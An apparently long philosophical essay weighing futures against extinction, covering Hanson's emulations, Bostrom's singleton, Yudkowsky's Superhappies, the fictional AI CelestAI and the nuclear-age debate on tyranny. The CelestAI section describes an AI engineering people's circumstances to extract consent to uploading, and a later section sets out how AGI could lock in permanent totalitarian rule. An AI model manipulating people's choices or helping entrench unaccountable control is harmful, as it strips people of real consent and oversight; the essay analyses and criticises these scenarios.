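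This is a good reason to doubt that the first ems would be mindless drones, but a weaker reason to expect human traits to last, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. His timeline makes those traits less likely to last, because an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through two thousand years in a two-year era, which gives researchers a long time to improve on the human mind. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply points out that the incentive would be strong, since a company would gain by switching to an em that does the same work with 10 per cent less computing power.

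Alexander thinks the Ascended Economy, at the far end of his spectrum, might be morally neutral, either because nothing in it is conscious or because its minds are in a permanent state of artificial pleasure. Ordinary humans might live well in their own enclaves, supported by their investments. He ranks this only slightly below a future with a friendly superintelligence, which presumably puts it far above extinction.

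The humans' safety is less certain than this suggests. The book compares them to today's retirees, whom younger people rarely kill or rob. But Hanson wrote in his 2023 post that peaceful retirement is far from assured if culture changes as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years.

Alexander also doubted that ems would come before human-level AI. Hanson had estimated, largely from informal conversations with researchers, that such AI would probably take at least 400 years. He thought emulation might take about a century. Since then AI has advanced very quickly, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The wage argument applies to any software that can replace a worker, but the argument that useful human traits would survive is much weaker for AI systems, because they aren't copies of human brains.

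### Controlling evolution

As a remedy, Bostrom proposes changing which ems succeed. Suppose a government taxes every em who does nothing but work, at 0.11 a year. Investors will stop copying these ems when the wage falls to 1.11, because after tax they earn exactly what they cost. At that wage, the poet who spends a tenth of her working time on poems earns 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, so she can survive alongside them.

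But if one country has no such tax, wages there can fall to 1, and its firms can undercut everybody else's. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wages could similarly put the places that adopt them at a disadvantage. Bostrom therefore argues that only global coordination could work. It would be provided by what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that everybody enforces. It would have to be in place before minds that care only about growth had become too powerful to tax.

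An authority that can decide which minds may multiply could do great harm. It might protect a cruel or stupid idea of the good life, and its power to control evolution would also help it suppress opposition. Hanson notes that global limits on copying would require strong surveillance, and Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could go badly. The outsourced society is worth about zero, so a singleton that prevented it but kept people permanently in misery would be worse.

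A singleton may not be the only way for humanity to avoid living near subsistence. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's earlier posts on the subject, starts by listing six possible ways. It also warns against calling an outcome inevitable just because we can't think of an alternative.

### Subsistence as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson now sees the pressure that worries his critics as a possible remedy for what he considers the drift of modern culture. He argues that norms change faster than they used to, the world has fewer distinct cultures, and wealth protects societies from the consequences of bad habits. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* explains that he sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects that population will eventually shrink, innovation will stop, and the descendants of insular, high-fertility groups will take over. He was still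 speaking about this in 2026, in a short talk called *Cultural Drift*.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggests that ems or AIs might escape cultural drift. Their wages would quickly fall to subsistence, and poverty, disease and war could then threaten them as they threatened our ancestors, so cultures that worked badly would fail. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds that people may be willing to let capitalism shape AIs much more than they let it shape humans. This solution could fail if people love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to tie them to human culture.

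Hanson can consistently accept strange descendants and worry about cultural drift, because he mainly objects to changes that leave a culture unable to sustain itself. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he applies the same standard to whatever comes after humanity. But a culture can be good at surviving without being good for anyone in it, and Bostrom's unconscious modules might survive extremely well.

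## Two stories in which a stronger power remakes humanity

Hanson's ems arise through competition, without anybody planning them. In two widely read stories, a much stronger power remakes humanity on purpose and means well. The aliens in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) can't bear other creatures' pain, so they intend to change people, even without everyone's agreement, until nobody suffers. The machine in *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who calls himself Iceman, gives people happy lives as cartoon ponies after getting each person to agree.

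### The Superhappies' offer

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, wanted his story to illustrate some points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. A human spaceship meets two alien species near an exploded star. The first, the Babyeaters, eat their own children, who are conscious and take days to die in their parents' stomachs. The Babyeaters think this is right, but the humans are so horrified that they consider stopping it by force. The second species, the Superhappies, arrive later and are about as horrified by human pain as the humans are by the eating of the children.

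The chapter *Three Worlds Decide* sets out the Superhappies' terms:

- Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children become conscious. The Superhappies could still give the children an instinct to scream and run away.
- Humans and Babyeaters would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- Humans and Superhappies would have extra babies and eat most of them just before they become conscious, to compensate the Babyeaters.
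- Superhappies would learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour and take pleasure in more complex things, provided that their total pleasure didn't fall much.

Humans would also receive something untranslatable that the Superhappies believe would enhance love.

This offer is not really optional. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and plan to change them by force. They hope humans will be "more reasonable", but the aliens have better technology and think faster, and one of the crew doubts that humans are free to refuse.

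Akon, the ship's commander, is inclined to accept. He thinks the Superhappies have been fair because they are offering compensation, which the humans hadn't thought to offer the Babyeaters. He also suspects the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. He expects people to become only a little less than human, since they would still have art, stories and love.

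A commenter on the chapter objected that Superhappy art and jokes are worth almost nothing to the other two species. This is a good objection, because someone who takes your house and leaves you a painting you don't want hasn't compensated you, even if he worked hard on the painting.

The Superhappies have a stronger argument for removing pain from children, because a child with a broken arm hasn't decided that pain is worth keeping, as an adult may. Another reader suggested switching pain off by default and letting people turn it on. That would protect children and leave adults free to choose, but the Superhappies' terms don't include it.

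### Fifteen billion people on Huygens

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. He told readers that the second would become the "True Ending" only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the first, and somebody did.

In the first ending, humanity keeps the agreement and the Superhappies come to carry it out. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves after learning the terms, so they evidently think being changed would be worse for them than dying.

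In the True Ending, the ship's Confessor takes over. His job is to stun a commander who has gone mad. Akon is sane, but he would keep his word, so the Confessor stuns him anyway. Ships can travel between stars only along fixed routes, and the aliens' route to Earth runs through a human colony called Huygens. The crew fly there and make its sun explode. This cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity but leaves them free to rescue the Babyeaters' children.

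About 15 billion people live at Huygens, and the crew give them three hours and 41 minutes' warning. A leading official there says this isn't enough time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, though eight hours would be enough to evacuate everyone. If adults fare no better than children, more than 13.5 billion people die.

None of them agreed to this. When the official asks whether the aliens intend to wipe out humanity, the ship's pilot replies only that the aliens' values are incompatible with ours and that they are skilled at biotechnology. The crew kill billions of people without asking them, and mislead them about the reason, to save humanity from a change it hadn't freely accepted. The pilot dies shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

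Such a large sacrifice doesn't have to mean that the crew think the altered future is worse than extinction. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, that the human future is worth 0.5 if the Superhappies never arrive, and that losing Huygens lowers this to 0.49. Blowing up the sun then has the better outcome if the altered future is worth less than 0.49, even if that future is much better than extinction.

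According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions to the story is that the first ending is better than the True Ending. These readers have a strong case. The eaten babies are never conscious, so the most disgusting term doesn't hurt them. A hedonist would welcome the end of pain. An objective list theorist could say that people would lose something valuable, perhaps courage or the sympathy that comes from having been hurt, but they would keep art and love. Neither view gives much reason to think that living this way would be worse than not existing.

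### A machine that asks first

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, as TV Tropes summarises it, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, an AI expert who runs a games studio, builds an AI version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. She gives this AI, called CelestAI, the single goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI works out how to copy human minds into the game, where people live as ponies in a land called Equestria. She uploads only people who consent.

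She gets consent easily because she understands human psychology extremely well and thinks much faster than we do. TV Tropes notes that she is also gaining enough influence over the real world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first.

Even a much less talented persuader could do well under her rules, because a person who says no can change their mind and a person who says yes can't. Suppose that on any given day you have only a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, and that CelestAI asks once a day. The chance that you have agreed after n days is

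1 − 0.99^n,

if your answer each day doesn't depend on your earlier ones. After 500 days this is about 99.3 per cent. You would have refused on nearly every day of your life, and you would almost certainly be a pony.

Each person who emigrates may be acting freely, but together they also put pressure on those who stay. The first to leave come from a working society, but civilisation collapses as more people go. The last few people on Earth have to choose between a happy life as a pony and a lonely one in the ruins, and hardly anyone would call that choice free. In Weijers's surveys, far more people accepted a place in an experience machine when their friends and family had already gone.

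Unlike the Superhappies, CelestAI can fairly claim that she forces nobody. But consent normally matters because it lets people protect their own interests and run their own lives. A patient's signature on a consent form means little if the surgeon has spent months arranging for him to lose his job, his friends and every other treatment. CelestAI's rule stops her from uploading anyone who still refuses, but it does very little to protect their power to refuse.

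The Superhappies at least tell people plainly what they are going to do. Someone who values honesty might prefer them to CelestAI, even though only CelestAI asks permission.

### What people lose, and whether they would want it back

The Superhappies alter what people can feel and want, whereas CelestAI changes people's bodies, surroundings and company but tries to satisfy the values they already have. If being human depends mainly on what we care about, a pony in Equestria may be more human than a person the Superhappies have altered. The pony could probably still follow *Romeo and Juliet*, and so pass Hoel's Shakespeare Test. Someone who had never had any romantic troubles might not understand why the characters were so upset.

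Hardly anyone in either story would want to go back. A human who no longer feels pain would have to ask for pain to return. In Equestria, a wish to be human again would be an unsatisfied value, so CelestAI has a strong reason to prevent anyone from forming it. We can't learn much from this about whether the change was good, for the same reason that we couldn't learn much from the contentment of Huxley's citizens.

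John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* that when we compare two pleasures, we should trust people who have experienced both. By this standard the ponies and the altered humans are better judges than we are, because they remember our way of life and we have never tried theirs. But the change may have altered the values they judge by, as Blackford said of radical enhancement.

A temporary change would be a better test. People could live as ponies or without pain for a year, then return to their old minds with their memories intact before deciding. They would judge by their original values but know much more than they do now. Neither the Superhappies nor CelestAI proposes this. A power confident in its offer would risk little by proposing it, unless it feared that people would take too long to decide.

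### Utopia or horror story?

Iceman's readers disagree about whether Equestria is a good place. According to TV Tropes, some people needed to be told that the story is meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the forum of the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, calls humanity absurdly lucky to get such an outcome from such a careless experiment. Most people survive as minds recognisably descended from their old ones, and their values are satisfied. But the post still recommends tighter rules on consent.

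Much of the disagreement comes from three features of the story. One is that CelestAI makes new ponies to be each person's friends. These ponies are complete people with minds of their own, but she designed them to suit one particular person. Some readers will find this no stranger than having children in the hope of loving them, while others will feel that someone who could never have disliked you isn't quite a friend.

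Another is that people no longer run anything. They may have adventures and build towns, but whatever happens to them is part of CelestAI's plan to keep them satisfied. Anyone who wants humanity to decide its own future has lost that completely, though someone who wants only a happy life won't mind.

The most serious problem is that CelestAI takes other planets apart for their resources, including some with intelligent life. TV Tropes raises the question of what those beings had to go through. If humanity had died out before anyone built her, they would have been left alone. Suppose the ponies' lives are worth 10 and the civilisations she destroys would have been worth 15. Her future is then 5 worse than extinction, even though everyone descended from humans is delighted with it. A total utilitarian might answer that the same matter can support far more happy ponies than aliens, so the total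 could be positive. Many people would still regard this as a terrible way to achieve it.

Iceman later stopped endorsing the story as a forecast. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) argues that none of the AI systems people had built looked anything like CelestAI, because none pursued a fixed goal as she does. This argument is about how likely her world is, not whether it would be good.

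### Less bad than death, and worse

In the essay *Varieties of Doom*, John David Pressman uses Iceman's story to question what people mean by the chance of "doom" from AI. He thinks the word covers at least seven kinds of outcome, some less bad than death and others worse, and that lumping them together creates an illusion of agreement.

Pressman discusses Equestria under the mildest kind, which he calls existential ennui. Machines become better than people at everything, including being friends, and people wallow in their inferiority. CelestAI could satisfy every pony by herself, but Pressman reasons that she makes other friends for them because people would resent spending every day with somebody better than them at everything. Nobody in this world has to die, but he describes its inhabitants as hungry ghosts in a terrarium. He also says that, despite the horror, the story mainly makes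 readers want to go there.

Further down his list, machines kill everyone. Pressman thinks it matters a great deal which machines. One possibility is a successor species that is something like us and goes on to settle the universe. The other is a "paperclipper", which turns everything it can reach into something worthless, such as paper clips. To show why the difference matters, he imagines two buttons:

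- Button one carries a 15 per cent chance of a disaster, such as nuclear war, that kills about 95 per cent of people and leaves the survivors permanently unable to rebuild an industrial society.
- Button two carries a 10 per cent chance that a successor species kills everyone and then creates a future 70 per cent as good as the one we could have had.

Pressman would press button two, but if the killer were a paperclipper he would press button one.

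His first choice is easy to defend by expected value. Suppose that a future without either disaster is worth 1. The survivors in button one would live on for perhaps a million years, which is so little compared with what the universe could support that it rounds to 0. Button one is then worth 0.85. If the killers' future is worth x, button two is worth

0.9 + 0.1x.

With x = 0.7 that comes to 0.97, so button two is better.

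But if a paperclipper's universe is worthless, x is 0 and button two is worth 0.9, still more than button one's 0.85. Button one is better only if x is below −0.5. So either Pressman thinks a universe of paper clips is far worse than an empty one, or he isn't judging by expected value alone and may, for example, put extra weight on some humans surviving. A paperclipper could also be worse than extinction for the same reason as CelestAI, if it destroyed other civilisations as it spread.

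### Williams and the wiser aliens

A person might accept that the Superhappies would make the world better and still want to fight them. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this could be reasonable. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said in a lecture that some philosophers attack special concern for human beings as a prejudice like racism, and that their attack projects human attitudes onto the universe. His essay of the same name appeared in 2006, after his death. Grau (2016) sets out and defends its argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

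Williams starts from the claim that nothing matters to the universe. He thinks we can care about human beings simply because they matter more to us. His opponents say that other features count instead, such as being rational or able to suffer. Williams asks why those features count. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings, so both views have the same basis. If those features are simply better, his opponents seem to need the cosmic scale of importance that they claim to have given up.

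Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than us. They conclude that the world would be better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us altogether. Somebody who cares only about rationality and welfare may be obliged to help them. Williams thinks we could instead resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its way of life against a group that wants to absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence, but he doesn't think that makes all of them illegitimate.

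Williams says the only question left is then "which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this question in discussing malevolent aliens who attack Earth. That case is too easy, since nearly everyone would side with the people under attack. Williams's case is hard because his aliens may be right about us. The Superhappies make the question harder still, since they would leave us alive and happier than before.

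### Singer, Savulescu and the ideal observer

The philosopher Peter Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever conclude that our species had to be removed. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should reject our tribal instincts and accept it.

Singer also disputes Williams's attack on the ideal observer, an imaginary being who takes everyone's experiences into account equally. Some philosophers use this being to explain what impartial judgement is. Williams says that a being who took on all the world's suffering would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet, which would mean that our world is already worse than extinction. Singer replies that the observer should also take on everyone's happiness, and that only an extreme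 pessimist would then expect it to want annihilation.

Grau thinks Singer has missed the point. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a happy world if it means torturing one child to death. On Grau's reading, any decent being who felt all that suffering would choose to end it, however much joy there also was.

Singer has the stronger argument here. A mind that broke down under the pain of eight billion people would be a poor judge of whether their lives were worth living, just as someone with a migraine is a poor judge of whether their whole year was. Also, Alyosha's refusal to create a world that requires torturing a child doesn't show that he would destroy an existing world and everyone in it. Grau accepts that these are different choices.

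Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on little more than genes and who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't be what we care about. Grau replies that Williams means our everyday idea of a human being, not a biologist's definition, and that the everyday idea would easily include the silicon people. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

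This reply makes it harder to use Williams against transhumanism. If our idea of humanity is loose enough to include people made of silicon, it may also include uploaded ponies who remember their childhoods, or humans who no longer feel pain. Loyalty to humanity could then be a reason to stand by these people rather than wish they had never existed.

Savulescu does allow us to resist aliens who want to kill us, but on grounds of self-interest. Even if the aliens were morally in the right, he says, we might have most reason to save ourselves, as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. Savulescu also passes over the case Williams found difficult, in which the aliens alter us painlessly. He concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing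 the human line.

### Scott Alexander's alien fleet

Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) begins with a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander could accept some digital successors. He hopes they would be conscious, exist as many distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy, but he says something would still bother him even if they met all these conditions.

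To explain what it is, he imagines a huge alien fleet heading for Earth to kill everyone and take its resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander asks whether we should use a computer virus that could stop them, and bets that even Page would say yes. He doubts that using it would be prejudice, and asks whether we would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people.

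But Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property rather than to loyalty, and says that aliens who want to kill us aren't as superior as they think. Those rights also explain why a human fleet on its way to exterminate peaceful aliens should turn round, which loyalty can't explain because it would favour supporting our own side.

The Superhappies are also fairly easy to judge in terms of rights. They would kill no humans if humanity kept to the deal, but would violate people's liberty by changing them against their will. CelestAI is harder to judge. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't use force, and CelestAI doesn't use force on people who refuse to emigrate. Whether she violates the rights of those who agree depends on whether their consent is valid when she has arranged their lives to obtain it.

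### What loyalty can justify

A mother who saves her own child from drowning instead of two strangers needn't think that two deaths are better than one. She has a special reason to save her child, and a stranger's mother would have the same reason to save hers. Loyalty to humanity seems to work the same way. It may entitle us to resist the Superhappies, but a loyal Superhappy would be equally entitled to support her own side. If loyalty settled which future was better, the same future would be both better and worse.

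Williams would probably not accept this, because he doesn't think there is a neutral point of view from which one future is simply better. He could say that the altered future is worse for us, and that "worse for us" is the only kind of worse we can intelligibly talk about. Even if he is right, loyalty doesn't obviously make the altered future worse, from our own point of view, than an empty Earth. Loyalty gives us a reason to want humanity to continue as it is, and that doesn't happen in either future.

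The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related idea, that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. This is a plausible objection to trading ordinary human life for a painless version. It is at least as strong an objection to extinction, which would destroy ordinary human life without replacing it.

If the right to resist comes from loyalty to humanity, that loyalty also limits it, because the people at Huygens were human too. Most of humanity would not have expected loyalty to the species to require killing 13.5 billion of its members. Someone could reasonably fight the Superhappies, or hide from them, and still think the Confessor went much too far.

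Loyalty can make people prefer that something end rather than change. A devoted reader might rather see a newspaper close than have a new owner turn it into propaganda under the same name. Someone who felt this way about humanity could sincerely say that it would be better for us to die out than to become contented ponies. But the ponies, unlike a newspaper, enjoy their lives, and it is hard to see why those lives should count as worse than nothing because they fall short of something other people were loyal to.

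## Permanent total rule: the nuclear-age debate on survival without freedom

The crew who blew up the sun at Huygens sacrificed billions of people so that a stronger power couldn't remake the rest. In the 1950s, serious writers debated a similar choice in real life. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and many people feared that a war between them would end humanity. The writers asked whether survival would still be worth having if the only way to rule out that war was to let the whole world fall under Soviet rule. Both answers had slogans, "better red than dead" and "better dead than red".

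### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers and his Jewish wife lived in Germany under totalitarian Nazi rule until American troops reached Heidelberg in 1945. In *The Future of Mankind*, published in German in 1958, he considered two dangers together. The nuclear bomb could destroy human life, and total rule, meaning government control of every part of life, could destroy whatever makes human life worth living. According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight and refused to accept total rule as a way to escape the bomb.

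His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Staying alive isn't enough for a truly human life, which also requires freedom.
2. Total rule destroys freedom.
3. So a humanity that survives under total rule has lost the life worth living.
4. People may risk their lives for a life worth living, and this applies to the life of humanity as a whole as well as to each person's own.

Jaspers didn't want a war. He thought a nuclear war would probably come unless people changed, and he hoped fear of the bomb would change enough of them, one by one, to make a politics without war possible.

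It isn't clear whether Jaspers thought total rule was worse than extinction. If total rule only took away everything of value, life under it would be worth about zero, the same as extinction. But he also wrote that people under perfected total rule wouldn't even live like animals in nature, and he called their condition "an artificial horror", which suggests a value below zero.

His refusal to surrender doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose that a free future is worth 0.5 and a world under total rule is worth 0.3, which is far better than extinction. Resistance leads to extinction with probability e and otherwise keeps the world free. It has the better expected outcome if

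(1 − e) × 0.5 > 0.3,

so e has to be below 40 per cent. Someone can therefore accept a frightening risk of extinction to stay free and still think that total rule is much better than extinction. The real test is whether they would choose certain extinction over certain total rule.

The second step is the weakest as a description of actual governments. People under Hitler and Stalin still fell in love, told forbidden jokes and brought up children, and Jaspers went on writing philosophy after the Nazis banned him from publishing. His claim is more plausible for a government with perfect control, which no government of his time had.

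### Russell and Hook

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was on the other side. In January 1958 he proposed halting nuclear weapons production, by Britain alone if necessary, as The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) reports. That April the American philosopher Sidney Hook published an article on the subject in The New Leader, and Russell replied there in May. In a handwritten note catalogued as the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004), Russell recalled that they had argued about "whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory".

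Russell disliked communism intensely, but he thought extermination would be worse because it is permanent, while a bad government can improve or fall.

He had been less cautious just after the Second World War, when he suggested that the United States could use its monopoly on atomic bombs to force the Soviet Union to give up developing its own. His later position need not mean that he had changed how he ranked the outcomes. A war in 1946 would have been terrible but couldn't have killed everyone, whereas by 1958 it was reasonable to fear that a war might.

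Hook thought the Cold War was about freedom, including the freedom to say no to tyranny. But he rejected the choice that the slogans offered. Writing in Partisan Review, Hook (1962) called it absurd to think that the West could only fight a nuclear war or surrender, since it was then doing neither. The balance of terror might hold until both sides agreed to disarm under proper inspection. Someone who thinks this likely can support keeping the bomb without believing that tyranny is worse than extinction.

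He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". People would still know how to build nuclear weapons after a surrender, and communist states could fight each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969. If surrender leaves some risk of extinction, it provides less safety than Russell's side supposed.

### Whose lives are at stake

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, objected to Jaspers's talk of sacrifice. Bousquet reports that Anders considered it murder to volunteer millions of people for death. Jaspers could offer his own life for freedom, but a nuclear war would also kill children, people in neutral countries and Soviet citizens who had never chosen their government.

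Extinction would also take away much of the point of sacrifice. Someone who died fighting Hitler could hope that others would live in freedom and remember them. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay from 1957, Anders (2013) writes that humanity as a whole has become "killable", and that past generations would die along with the present one. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau admired Jaspers's book but argued similarly that a sacrificial death serves nothing if the war destroys society and history.

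A defender of Jaspers could reply that resistance only risks these deaths, and that surrender also imposes something terrible on people who never agreed to it. This is fair, but the argument then depends heavily on the size of the risk, and Anders had a reason to distrust anyone who felt relaxed about it. He thought our power to destroy had outgrown our power to imagine the results. We are horrified by the thought of killing a handful of people, yet we can plan for the deaths of a hundred thousand without feeling much.

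His objection is about what anyone is morally allowed to do, so permanent total rule could still be worse than extinction. Even then, it might be wrong to kill billions of people to prevent it.

### Jonas and the ban on gambling with humanity

Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, tried to rule out both disasters with a single principle. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he says we must never gamble with either the existence or the essence of humanity. The positive version, quoted in The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), tells us to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Anders's work anticipated the idea of global responsibility in Jaspers and Jonas, and may have influenced them.

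Jonas thought that a person is allowed to gamble with their own life and may even have a right to end it, but that humanity has no right to commit suicide. This rules out staking all human life, as Jaspers was willing to do. But Jonas agreed with Jaspers that bare survival isn't enough. The survivors must still be human in the sense that matters, which for Jonas meant above all that they can take responsibility for what they do.

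That is why he extended the principle from war to biology. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had already discussed three ways technology might remake people. The first was a much longer life. If hardly anyone died, there would be little room for births, and the world would lose the young people who see it with fresh eyes. The second was the control of behaviour. Doctors might begin by relieving mental illness and end by calming difficult pupils or angry citizens, so that nobody had to ask why they were difficult or angry. The third was genetic engineering, which raised the question of who had the right or the wisdom to decide what future people should be like. Any of these could change humanity gradually and with good intentions, unlike a war.

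The principle gives no guidance when existence and essence conflict. If keeping the bomb risks extinction and giving it up risks total rule, Jonas forbids both. We then have to compare the two risks, which an absolute ban was meant to make unnecessary.

It is also hard to say what belongs to the essence of humanity. The Transnational explains genuine human life in terms of autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. Jaspers's total rule clearly destroys autonomy. But if vulnerability is also essential, the Superhappies' cure for pain would violate the principle even if everybody freely accepted it. Far fewer people would agree that this was as bad as extinction.

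### The case for waiting

Russell's point that governments can fall is the strongest reply to anyone who would choose extinction over tyranny. It is an argument from option value, the value of surviving because the future can still be corrected later, which extinction would make impossible.

Suppose that a tyranny which never ends is worth −0.2, and that a future in which humanity eventually recovers its freedom is worth +0.5, even after counting the years of tyranny. If r is the chance of recovery, survival is better than extinction when

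r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × (−0.2) > 0.

This simplifies to 0.7r > 0.2, so r has to be above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The threshold would be about 9 per cent for a milder tyranny valued at −0.05, and about 67 per cent for one valued at −1.

A 29 per cent chance of recovery at first seems easy to reach. Even a very stable tyranny, with only a 1 per cent chance of falling in any century, would have about a 29 per cent chance of falling within 3,400 years and over a 99.99 per cent chance within 100,000 years. As long as the chance per century stays the same, recovery only requires enough time, and humanity could have hundreds of millions of years.

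But a tyranny can fall without humanity recovering, as happened in Russia when the tsars gave way to Lenin and then Stalin. The calculation should use the chance of a lasting recovery, which is lower than the chance that a particular government falls.

Extinction may not be quite as final as the argument assumes, either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, there would be a better than even chance of another species eventually building a civilisation. Say the chance is 50 per cent, that such a civilisation would be worth 0.4 compared with a permanently empty world, and that a human tyranny would prevent it from arising. Extinction is then worth 0.2 on this measure. If −0.2 and +0.5 are also measured from the permanently empty world, survival is better only if

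r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × (−0.2) > 0.2,

which raises the break-even chance to 57 per cent.

### How a tyranny could stop ending

The option-value argument is much weaker if the chance of recovery falls over time. Jaspers saw this danger as early as 1945. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he warned that if the English-speaking countries became dictatorships too, no outside power would be left to free people as foreign armies had freed Germany.

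Hook made a similar but more detailed argument against those who hoped to resist after a surrender. Resistance to Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or still fighting him. A communist dictatorship could set up fake underground groups to catch real rebels. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to destroy any region that sheltered a resistance movement. Hook predicted that people would then use the arguments for disarming to justify handing over the rebels, since nobody could survive a refusal.

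The economist Caplan puts more weight on what happens when the ruler dies. A totalitarian government lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. If free countries exist, the government has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but contact with a freer and richer society may make those leaders stop believing in the system. He concludes that the main dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any move towards world government (quoted in Econlib, 2005).

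MacAskill describes technologies that might solve this problem and several others. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, will arrive and speed up technological progress enormously. Each of the usual ways in which a tyranny ends could then disappear:

- Rulers die. An ageless ruler would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.
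- People rebel, or soldiers refuse to shoot them. AI systems could watch everybody, and robot soldiers could be incapable of disobeying.
- Children grow up with different values from their parents. Designers could choose the values of new people, whether digital or biological, so that nobody would ever want to rebel.
- Rival states invade or set a tempting example. A world government has no rivals.
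- Something unexpected happens, such as a famine or a disruptive invention. Better forecasting would prevent many disasters, and a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises.

A government could also make its institutions enforce themselves by giving an AGI the goal of upholding a constitution, putting it in charge of the police and army, and storing copies of it in many places. Whenever the government suspected that the AGI had drifted from its purpose, it could load the original copy and ask it to check. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

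A government does not have to start out with the means to rule permanently. If it is secure for ten years, it could use them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

Some numbers show how much difference it makes. Suppose that a tyranny has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first stage, 5 per cent in its second, 2.5 per cent in its third, and so on, halving every time. The chance that it ever falls is

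1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) ≈ 19 per cent,

however long humanity waits. With the earlier values of −0.2 and +0.5, this tyranny would be worse than extinction. If the chance in the first stage were 20 per cent instead of 10, and halved in the same way, the total would be about 35 per cent and survival would be better. What happens in the first few years of such a government could therefore settle whether it was better for humanity to survive.

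### Permanent doesn't have to mean miserable

Lock-in lowers the chance of recovery, but some ways of achieving it could also make the tyranny less bad. MacAskill thinks that after AGI a dictator's subjects would more likely support him, because somebody would have designed them to. He says most people instead picture an enforced dystopia, in which the population secretly hates the regime. A ruler who knows that nobody will ever rebel doesn't need surveillance or terror, so such a world might resemble Huxley's more than Orwell's. If its people were really happy, its value could be above zero, which would make survival better than extinction even with no chance of recovery.

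Jaspers and Jonas would not find this reassuring, since engineered docility destroys freedom and responsibility more thoroughly than any secret police could. But they would need a further argument to show that the lives of contented subjects, like those of Huxley's citizens, are worse than not existing.

Docile people aren't necessarily happy, though, because a ruler could remove the wish to rebel and leave the misery. MacAskill also worries that a world dictator is more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that if AI systems can suffer, an oppressive state might use them in ways that badly harm them. Permanent rule seems most likely to be worse than extinction if it has victims like these who can't escape.

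### How likely is it?

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In the same chapter, he gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He admits that this takes a lot of guesswork.

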